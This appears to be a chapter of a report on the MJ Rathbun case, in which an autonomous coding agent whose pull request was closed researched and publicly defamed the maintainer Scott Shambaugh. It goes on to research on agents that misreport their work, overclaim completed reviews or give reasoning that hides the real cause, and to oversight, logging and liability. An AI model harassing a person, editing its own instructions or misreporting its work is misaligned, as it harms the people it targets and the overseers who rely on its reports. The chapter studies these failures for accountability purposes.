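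On the evening of Tuesday 10 February, MJ Rathbun began 59 hours of continuous activity on GitHub, the website where Matplotlib and many other projects keep their code. The agent offered a solution to Shambaugh's exercise in a pull request, a formal request to merge a change. Shambaugh closed the request, as the policy required.

Eight hours into the 59-hour period, the agent published a post of about 1,100 words on its website, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. The post combined this material with invented details to argue that he had rejected the code out of insecurity and prejudice. Willison (2026) recorded at the time that the agent then linked to the post in the closed request, adding "Judge the code, not the coder". A second post listed lessons from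 the dispute, including "Fight back".

Shambaugh published his first account on 12 February and asked the operator to get in touch. By then the agent had apologised in the discussion of the request and in another post. But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept sending code to other projects. The operator came forward six days after the attack and had kept the agent running throughout. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

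### A setup that needed almost no attention

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that had taken that name less than two weeks earlier. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) describes OpenClaw as running on the user's own machine, working with any language model and storing its data locally, with no central server. The operator put it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from their personal files, and gave it its own accounts. They also switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

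These precautions protected the operator but not the people the agent might write about, and they made model providers less likely to notice a problem.

The agent largely prompted itself. The operator told it to create and manage its own scheduled reminders to check for mentions of its name, find projects, write code, open pull requests and respond to comments. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that OpenClaw also wakes an agent about every half-hour, even if nobody has sent it a message. A maintainer's rejection could therefore set off a response while the operator was asleep.

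Each time the agent wakes, the software adds a file called SOUL.md to the model's prompt. The file describes the agent's personality, and both the operator and the agent can edit it. MJ Rathbun's version called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included the headings "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information.

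A reasonable person would say that the attack broke that rule, but only the model that wrote the attack was applying it. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is, with none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. He thinks the post follows easily from the file's instructions to hold strong opinions and call things out. Those instructions may explain some of it, but the agent did not follow the file consistently. It wrote 1,100 words even though the file made brevity mandatory.

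The operator also told the agent to blog often about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. As a result, the operator would normally see a report only after it was public. The agent still sent some messages about comments on its code. These were the operator's best chance of seeing a dispute develop, but the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". By their own account, the operator supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words.

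### Who was behind the attack

No outsider can check the operator's account of events. The operator begins the statement by refusing to give a name, according to the extracts bb88 published in *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun*. The agent published a personality file that matches the operator's except for a few missing lines at the end, but this is weak confirmation because the operator controlled the agent's machine. GitHub's public record is independent of the operator, but it covers only what the agent did on GitHub.

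Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives odds for each. The odds are his personal judgement, not the result of a calculation.

He puts the chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval at 75%. It was active at regular intervals day and night, and researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could. The posts contained obvious factual errors of the kind language models make. Their style differs from the operator's, which has spelling mistakes and wanders more, and they use straight apostrophes where the operator's statement uses curly ones. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit a troll's motive. The attack also stayed online after the apology, as though nobody was there to remove it.

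If the agent acted alone, its combative personality could have come from the operator or from its own edits. Mistakes such as "Your a scientific programming God" suggest a human author, while other lines read like a model's work. The operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file or changed, and says the agent spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote several lines and the agent edited or added others.

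Shambaugh thinks there is a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it. The operator could message the agent throughout the 59 hours, waited six days to come forward, and then gave what Shambaugh considers a half-hearted apology. The operator may have wanted attention. Someone launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story taking off on the discussion site Hacker News, which suggests a profit motive, though Shambaugh suspects it was opportunists with no connection to the operator.

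The remaining 5% covers the possibility that a human posed as an agent and either wrote the post or prompted a chatbot for it by hand. No attack of this type had happened before. An early study from Tsinghua University estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

Much of the evidence for the first explanation rules out a person doing the typing, but not a person instructing the agent. In the Casualty Actuarial Society's *the stem hero at the front lines of the ai revolution*, Shambaugh says that the attack took up only one or two of the 59 hours, so someone could have steered the agent for part of the time. A ten-word message would have been enough and would have left no trace on GitHub.

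There is less evidence about whether anyone sent such a message. The operator denies it, although one sentence of the denial, as Shambaugh reproduces it, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The sentences on either side deny involvement, so the word "not" is probably missing. The agent wrote in a later comment that its operator had given it guidance only after the incident, but Shambaugh puts little weight on this because the same comment is confused about who deployed the agent. Choosing between 75% and 20% therefore depends a good deal on whether one believes the operator, who is anonymous and has a reason to play down their part.

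Shambaugh argues that whether the operator wanted the attack matters little to the victims, since such attacks are easy to produce and hard to trace either way. But it affects a great deal what supervision could have achieved, because an operator who wanted the attack would have approved it, and only an outsider could have stopped it. As Shambaugh says, no company can switch off OpenClaw agents in general. However, MJ Rathbun published its code, comments and website through GitHub, which could have suspended its account.

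### Four missed chances to intervene

The counterfactuals below assume that the agent acted alone and that the operator's account is broadly true. Nobody has tested them by rerunning the agent under closer supervision.

The earliest chance to intervene would have come when a line such as "Don't stand down" entered the personality file. Software can detect such an edit without interpreting the text, by comparing the file with the last version the operator approved, and Bau Lab has a dashboard that tracks such edits. The operator could have restored the old file in seconds, before the agent had attacked anyone. But OpenClaw's default file includes text encouraging the agent to keep updating it, so there might have been many harmless alerts. Freezing the file would have avoided them but ended any test of how an agent's personality develops.

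An alert alone would probably not have prevented the attack. The operator would have had to see danger in a line that reads like ordinary encouragement, and if they had written the line themselves, there would have been no unapproved edit to report. The file already required the agent to tell the user about any change. If the agent did make the edits, either it did not report them or the operator ignored the reports.

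A better chance to intervene came when the agent had drafted a post attacking a named person but had not yet published it. The person's name was in the title, and software could have held any post naming a real person until the operator had read it. The agent used GitHub's command-line tool for its code, comments and website, so a rule about the tool would have blocked all of them or none. A rule based on where the agent was posting would have worked better. For example, the agent could have submitted posts to its website as pull requests for the operator to merge.

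*No One to Blame* (2026) describes the events from pull request to published attack as too fast for any human oversight to intervene. That is nearly true of monitoring, since if the agent took two hours to research, write and publish the post, an operator who checked once a day at a random time would have had about a one-in-twelve chance of catching it at work. But an operator can require approval before publication however fast the agent works. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal liability, treats the lack of human review before publication as a central fact in a case like this one.

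Approving each post that named someone would have taken the operator some time, since an agent that blogs about its dealings on GitHub will often name people for innocent reasons. If it wrote five posts a day and two of them named someone, the operator would have had 28 posts to read in two weeks, which would take nearly two hours at four minutes each. An operator in the habit of replying "respond how you want" might also have approved the attack without reading it. A flat ban on posts about named people would have avoided that risk without making the agent any worse at fixing bugs.

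Neither rule would have stopped the agent from making the same accusations in a comment on the closed request, because it had to be able to reply to maintainers. The accusations would probably have done less damage there, next to Shambaugh's explanation of why he closed the request.

The third chance to intervene required no extra monitoring. After posting the link to its attack, the agent told the operator about the negative feedback, and the operator replied "you should act more professional". Some people could already have read the post by then, but the operator could still have deleted it, corrected the invented details and explained where it came from. Acting sooner would have helped more. Complaints about code are common, so following up on every one would have meant many false alarms, at perhaps two minutes each. The operator would have needed to restrict the agent only in disputes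 where they found something wrong.

The operator replied without mentioning the post or anything wrong with it, which was as vague as the warnings that failed to help agents in the interruption experiments. According to the agent's later comment, the operator also told it to work things out with maintainers and not to waste tokens (the units of text that models process) on arguing. This guidance may have led to the apology, but it didn't get the attack taken down. The operator could have told the agent just as briefly to remove the post and stop writing about maintainers.

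The operator's last chance to intervene lasted six days. Shambaugh had publicly asked anyone who might be running the agent to check on it, and the story was spreading. A look at the agent's GitHub page would have alerted the operator to the problem. A rule suspending any agent whose operator fails to check in for 24 hours would also have stopped it, though too late to prevent the attack itself. Stopping the agent could not have undone the harm, but it would have spared other projects more unwanted requests, and deleting the post would have kept new readers from finding it.

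Suspending the agent for a day would have meant losing a day of bug-fixing, and a false alarm was unlikely because anyone could confirm Shambaugh's complaint by reading the post. A rule that suspended an agent after any complaint would be easier to abuse. Stopping the agent would not have spoiled the experiment either, because its unassisted behaviour was already on record. Shambaugh suspects that the operator saw the reaction and was too interested in the experiment to end it. If so, the operator already knew about the reaction, and better monitoring would have changed nothing in those six days.

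### Whether maintainers can just close the request

The operator argues that maintainers can close requests they don't want and block the account. This is a fair point about the code, because open-source projects invite strangers to contribute and a change doesn't affect the software until a maintainer merges it. Shambaugh calls closing this request routine, and he also sees considerable potential for agents to improve software.

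But Shambaugh did close the request, and the agent responded with the attack. Blocking its account would have kept it out of Matplotlib's discussions but wouldn't have affected what it published on its own website. The defence addresses the risk of bad code, but the harm came from what the agent published.

Even with code, the operator saves time but takes up that of the volunteers who review each request. Some projects also have no clear rule to apply. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) found that only two of the six policies it compared, those of Matplotlib and the compiler project LLVM, explicitly cover autonomous agents. The policy of SymPy, a mathematics library, did not cover MJ Rathbun. The project closed an amendment proposed on 13 February without adopting it, and the underlying issue was still open in May.

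The attack harmed Shambaugh, though he says he was never afraid. He spent hours that day drafting a reply. He reports that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its post. The technology site Ars Technica then published an article that attributed to him quotations an AI tool had made up, and later withdrew it. MJ Rathbun didn't write those quotations, but they show how an incident like this can produce new falsehoods that deleting the original post would not remove.

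Shambaugh was also unusually well prepared. He recognised that the author was an AI agent, had already removed his personal information from data brokers' sites, and had the time and skill to answer in public. Someone else might have thought the post was written by an obsessive person who could turn violent. The operator's apology, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, did not quite concede that any harm had occurred: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

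Shambaugh invited people to attempt the exercise he published for newcomers, but he did not agree to have an agent research his life and publish a theory about his character. He also got nothing in return, because the maintainers later decided the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the type of machine to be worth having.

In November 2026, Matias (2026) was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment, so it is unclear how common such attacks are. Even rare attacks would add up if many people ran these agents. If 200,000 people each ran one and one agent in 10,000 attacked somebody, there would be 20 victims, although every operator could have correctly predicted that their own agent was very unlikely to hurt anyone.

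The operator didn't need to involve strangers to test whether an agent can repair scientific software. The agent could have worked on its own copies of the projects, which open-source licences allow, and kept its blog private. The operator could then have read the fixes and submitted the ones they understood, in line with Matplotlib's policy.

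## What records and rules make an operator answerable

After the agent MJ Rathbun attacked him, Scott Shambaugh could read what it had posted on GitHub, but he didn't know who ran it or why it had written about him. Anyone an agent harms will want to know who ran it, what it did and why. An operator who watched the run can answer largely from memory. Otherwise, the operator needs records and has to start keeping them before anything goes wrong.

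For the club's dinner invitation, an email address registered to the club would show who ran the agent. A complete log of tool calls would show what the agent did, including the mailing for 6 May. To find out why it acted as it did, the club would also need the minutes as the agent received them, the instructions and saved notes it had at the time, and the model version.

### Who ran the agent

Shambaugh asked whoever ran MJ Rathbun to send him a unique key and then post the same key on one of the agent's accounts. This would have let the operator prove control of the agent without giving a name. But the method works only if the operator is willing to come forward.

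A model provider may not be able to identify an operator from its billing records, because the account billed for an agent's requests may belong to a company that runs agents for thousands of customers. Anthropic can't tell which API requests belong to the same run, and wants the industry to develop methods for linking them while protecting privacy. Even those methods would have given an incomplete record of MJ Rathbun's activity, because the agent's operator switched between providers. A victim's best lead is therefore usually the platform where the agent acted, which may have no information about the operator beyond an email address.

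### Which agent and which step went wrong

Most operators won't read the complete log of a long run. Researchers have built automatic methods that search failed runs for the responsible agent and the step where the decisive error occurred, and they check the results against human labels. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) began this work with Who&When, a collection of 184 failures by teams of agents. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has since done much better on the same runs. Its system maps which earlier steps each step took information from, then traces the failure back to its source.

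Two newer collections are harder. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records everything each agent received as well as what it produced. Runs in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) average 156 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When.

| Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 runs | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
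| Who&When, 184 runs | Deng and colleagues, 2026 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant, 220 runs | Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, 1,140 runs | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 51.1% | 24.1% |

Much of the gain on Who&When comes from the method, because the same model found the exact step only 17.9% of the time when it read the whole log at once. The TraceElephant figures come from a test in which the method was given the correct answer to the task and could rerun the agents. Without either advantage, it found the step 26.1% of the time. On the long runs, always naming the agent most often at fault for each type of task would have been right 40.3% of the time, so 51.1% is a modest result.

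Who&When mixes easier and harder runs. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step responsible in 46.0% of failures by automatically assembled teams, but in only 29.1% of failures by a hand-built team, whose runs are longer.

Some published scores are much higher because researchers planted the errors. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) found the exact faulty step in 90.9% of 6,257 runs with planted errors, but in only 27.1% of the natural failures in TraceElephant. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) show that wording can reveal planted errors. In runs from two agent systems, a simple classifier found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps from the wording of each step's reasoning, without checking whether a step contradicted the rest of the run. Those two systems supplied 57% of the runs in Duan and colleagues' test, and their method also relies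 on wording. An operator should expect results closer to 27% than to 91%.

People often disagree about which step to label in a long run. When two annotators labelled the same runs for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time.

The collections also define responsibility differently. Suppose one agent misreads the dinner date and a second, assigned to check the invitation, misses the mistake. LongRCA Bench would label the first agent responsible because it introduced the error, while TraceElephant would label the checker responsible because the run was recoverable until the check failed. Both definitions are reasonable, but a club that used either one to decide which agent's supplier should pay would be relying on a choice somebody else made when labelling the data.

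Failures are harder to attribute when the log is incomplete. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system's setup from the logs, accuracy in identifying the agent responsible fell from 66% to 54%, and accuracy in identifying the step where the failure occurred fell from 30% to 17%. They judged that at least 21% of the Who&When failures could not be reliably attributed from the agents' outputs alone.

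A log also has to cover the software around the agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that a model provider's content filter had crashed 26 of the 58 runs by Who&When's hand-built team, including the 25 that ended with an answer no agent had produced. The crashes hit the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, but human annotators blamed a different agent in 21 of those 25 runs, usually the one that browses the web. That agent may have made a mistake earlier, but it did not write the answer that counted as the failure. A method that learned to name the web agent as the cause would still score well on these runs.

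These methods also trace a fault only to agents in the log. They cannot show that the operator gave a bad instruction or should never have started the run, so an operator can use them to help find a fault but not to decide who is answerable for it.

### Written reasoning as an account of why

Someone who reads an agent's written reasoning to learn why it acted may miss the real cause. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers added hints about the answer to a set of questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

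*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether a model's answer depended on each step of its written reasoning. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. An unnecessary step isn't good evidence of what produced the answer, though it may still be true, since a model may know the answer and still write a sound justification.

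Both studies used questions with short answers, so the percentages may not apply to agents. Written reasoning can be very useful for finding a mistake in an agent run. When Xu and Gao removed the reasoning from runs with planted errors, GPT-4.1's accuracy at finding the faulty step fell from 58.8% to about 15%. A reader who sees "the dinner is on 6 May" in the reasoning can spot the misreading, even without learning why it happened.

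Session records often contain little reasoning. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found recorded reasoning in only 11.5% of 5,851 real coding sessions, and the median entry was 40 characters long.

The history of an agent's instructions can help show why it acted as it did. Shambaugh asked to see the history of MJ Rathbun's personality file because it would show when lines such as "Don't stand down" appeared. It would also show who added them, but only if the operator and the agent had edited the file under separate accounts. Someone with the file, the agent's memory and the same version of the model could rerun the agent from the moment Shambaugh closed its request, say twenty times with that line and twenty times without. If the agent attacked him in twelve of the runs with the line and one of the runs without it, that would be far better evidence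 of the cause than anything the agent wrote about its motives. The test becomes impossible once the provider retires the model, and it is less reliable if the web pages the agent read have changed.

### Relying on the agent's own summary

MJ Rathbun's operator followed the agent through its blog, and many people learn what a coding agent did from its closing message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these messages with the logs and found that the messages mentioned about one action in eleven. At that rate, a summary of the forty-step dinner run would mention about four actions. Some omission is reasonable, since few people want to hear about every file an agent opened. But the share was about the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a reader could not spot a bad session by how much the summary left out. Summaries also tended to resemble the agent's plan more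 closely when the agent had departed further from it.

Summaries also contain false claims. Yang, He and colleagues checked 435 work reports from the same collection of sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them (*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, 2026). In one session, an agent said its change would ensure that certain database tables existed, but its code discarded every command that should have created them. When the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared. After users challenged a claim like this, they sent another 4.3 messages on average to sort it out. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 679 user reports of agents misdescribing their own actions, 10.3% of the reports it analysed.

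Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files small enough for each model to read in full. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent saw no distinctive line from at least one file. It disclosed the gap in only 152 of those runs. In the other 622, it either claimed a complete review or did not mention what was missing. Across all 1,140 runs, the agent disclosed no gap in 988, and it had looked at every file in at most 37% of those.

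Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything. The problem is probably smaller for a task such as sending one invitation, which is harder to cut short than reviewing a large set of files.

Software can check a summary against the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector, based on GPT-6 Astra, that searches the log for evidence of each claim. It scored 93% on a measure that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight, about 13 points higher than the same model given a one-line request to find false claims. It would still accept a truthful report of a mistake, such as "I sent 300 invitations for 6 May".

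An operator with only a minute should therefore start with a list of irreversible actions that software has copied from the log. The list would usually be short, since only about one action in 310 in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions matched their pattern for irreversible commands. That pattern covered commands such as permanent deletions, and the club would have to add emails.

### What the law requires of operators

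The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to competent people and keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until December 2027 or later.

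Most low-stakes agents will fall outside these rules whenever they take effect. The high-risk category covers safety components of certain products and a list of uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, so it doesn't include sending invitations or fixing charting software. But the classification depends on what the system does, and an agent with a broad job can end up doing something on the list. Mona, the agent that ran a café in Stockholm, also found the café's staff. Recruitment is a listed use, so the café could come under rules its operator would not expect.

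The Act's definition of a user with legal duties also excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. It therefore probably doesn't cover a hobbyist like MJ Rathbun's operator, even when the agent affects strangers.

A newer duty, in Article 50 of the Act, covers more agents. Since August 2026, providers have had to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The duty does not require providers to disclose who runs the system, which is what Shambaugh needed to know.

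Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. To hold an operator liable, a victim still has to prove a recognised claim, such as negligence or defamation, and the operator can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault.

A case under such a law would depend heavily on the records. The injured person needs the operator's identity to know whom to sue. The action log helps prove that the agent caused the harm, and the instruction history helps show whether the operator could have foreseen it. An operator who wrote "Don't stand down" would find it harder to argue that an aggressive reply was unforeseeable than one whose agent added the line overnight.

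The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, gives companies a reason to keep records. It makes manufacturers liable for injury, damaged property and lost data caused by defective software, without proof of fault. If a manufacturer refuses a court order to hand over evidence, the court can presume the product was defective. The directive would not have helped Shambaugh much, because it doesn't cover harm to reputation and exempts free software supplied outside a business.

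### Responsibility without full control

AB 316 stops an operator from blaming the agent, but leaves open how much the operator should answer for. One option is strict responsibility, under which operators pay for any harm their agents do, even if the operators were not careless. Its main advantage is that operators gain nothing by failing to monitor their agents. If operators answered only for dangers they knew about, someone who never read the log could be better off in court than someone who read it and misjudged a warning. Operators can also limit what an agent has access to and switch it off, which the people it harms usually cannot do.

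The main objection to strict responsibility is that it can turn the operator into a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame and so protects the automated system and the company behind it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who described the idea in 2019, named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

A human supervisor can take the blame for a failure that the system's designers share. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and that software was not designed to warn the driver of a coming collision. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company. Both the driver and the people who designed the job were careless, since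 the job consisted of watching a car drive itself for hours.

When a club's secretary approves an agent's action, the log entry "approved by the secretary" makes the secretary look responsible, even if the screen showed only a command to run a script. The log should therefore also record what the secretary saw, how long they had to decide, and how many requests they had already answered. The club should also answer for its agent as an organisation, so that the blame doesn't fall on whichever volunteer was at the keyboard.

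Operators also have little information for judging an agent before they use it. The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, an academic survey of what developers disclose, covers 30 widely used agents. Of the 13 with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent's own behaviour: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no results from outside testers for 23, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. It is hard to hold an operator such as a club secretary fully responsible for a risk that the developer may have measured but not disclosed.

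MJ Rathbun's case is easier because the operator controlled whether the agent could publish at all, even though they could not have predicted the wording of the attack. The agent was wrong to argue, in a GitHub comment, that an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt.

A sensible rule would separate paying for harm from deserving blame for it. It is fair to make operators pay, even if they were not at fault, when they chose to let an agent contact strangers or publish without approval, because the victim had no choice. They should be able to recover the money from the developer if the product was at fault, but this strict responsibility could still ruin a hobbyist over one bad post. Blame should depend on what the operator knew and could have done, and records are essential for establishing both.

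### Agent IDs and the cost to anonymity

These rules help only if someone can find the operator. Shambaugh wants policies that require AI agents to be identifiable and their owners traceable, and that make platforms enforce both requirements. Alan Chan and colleagues had already examined identifiers and activity logs for agents in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), and warned that such measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

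An agent ID could work like a car's number plate. Everyone would see the number, but only a registry would hold the owner's name, and it would release the name only under a court order. This would protect operators from casual exposure, but not from a data breach or a government that abuses its access. Someone who uses an agent to publish evidence of an employer's wrongdoing has good reason to fear both.

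Enforcement could reduce privacy even more. An operator who wants to harass people can leave the ID off and let the agent pose as a person. To catch such agents, a platform would have to check that every account without an ID belongs to a human. Millions of people who have never used an agent might then have to prove who they are to post a comment.

IDs would therefore do more about careless operators than malicious ones, and a less intrusive measure may be enough for the careless ones. A platform such as GitHub could require every declared agent account to have a working contact address, forward complaints to it, and suspend the account if nobody replies within a day. The operator's name could stay private unless a court asked for it. Shambaugh would then have had a way to reach the operator on the first day.

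Complete logs create a similar conflict because they contain other people's personal information as well as a record of the agent's work. The log of the dinner run contains 300 members' email addresses and perhaps a few of their replies. The club could keep the log on its own computer, delete it after six months and disclose only the entries relevant to a complaint. A member who missed the dinner would need to see the minutes and the mailing, but not the other members' addresses.
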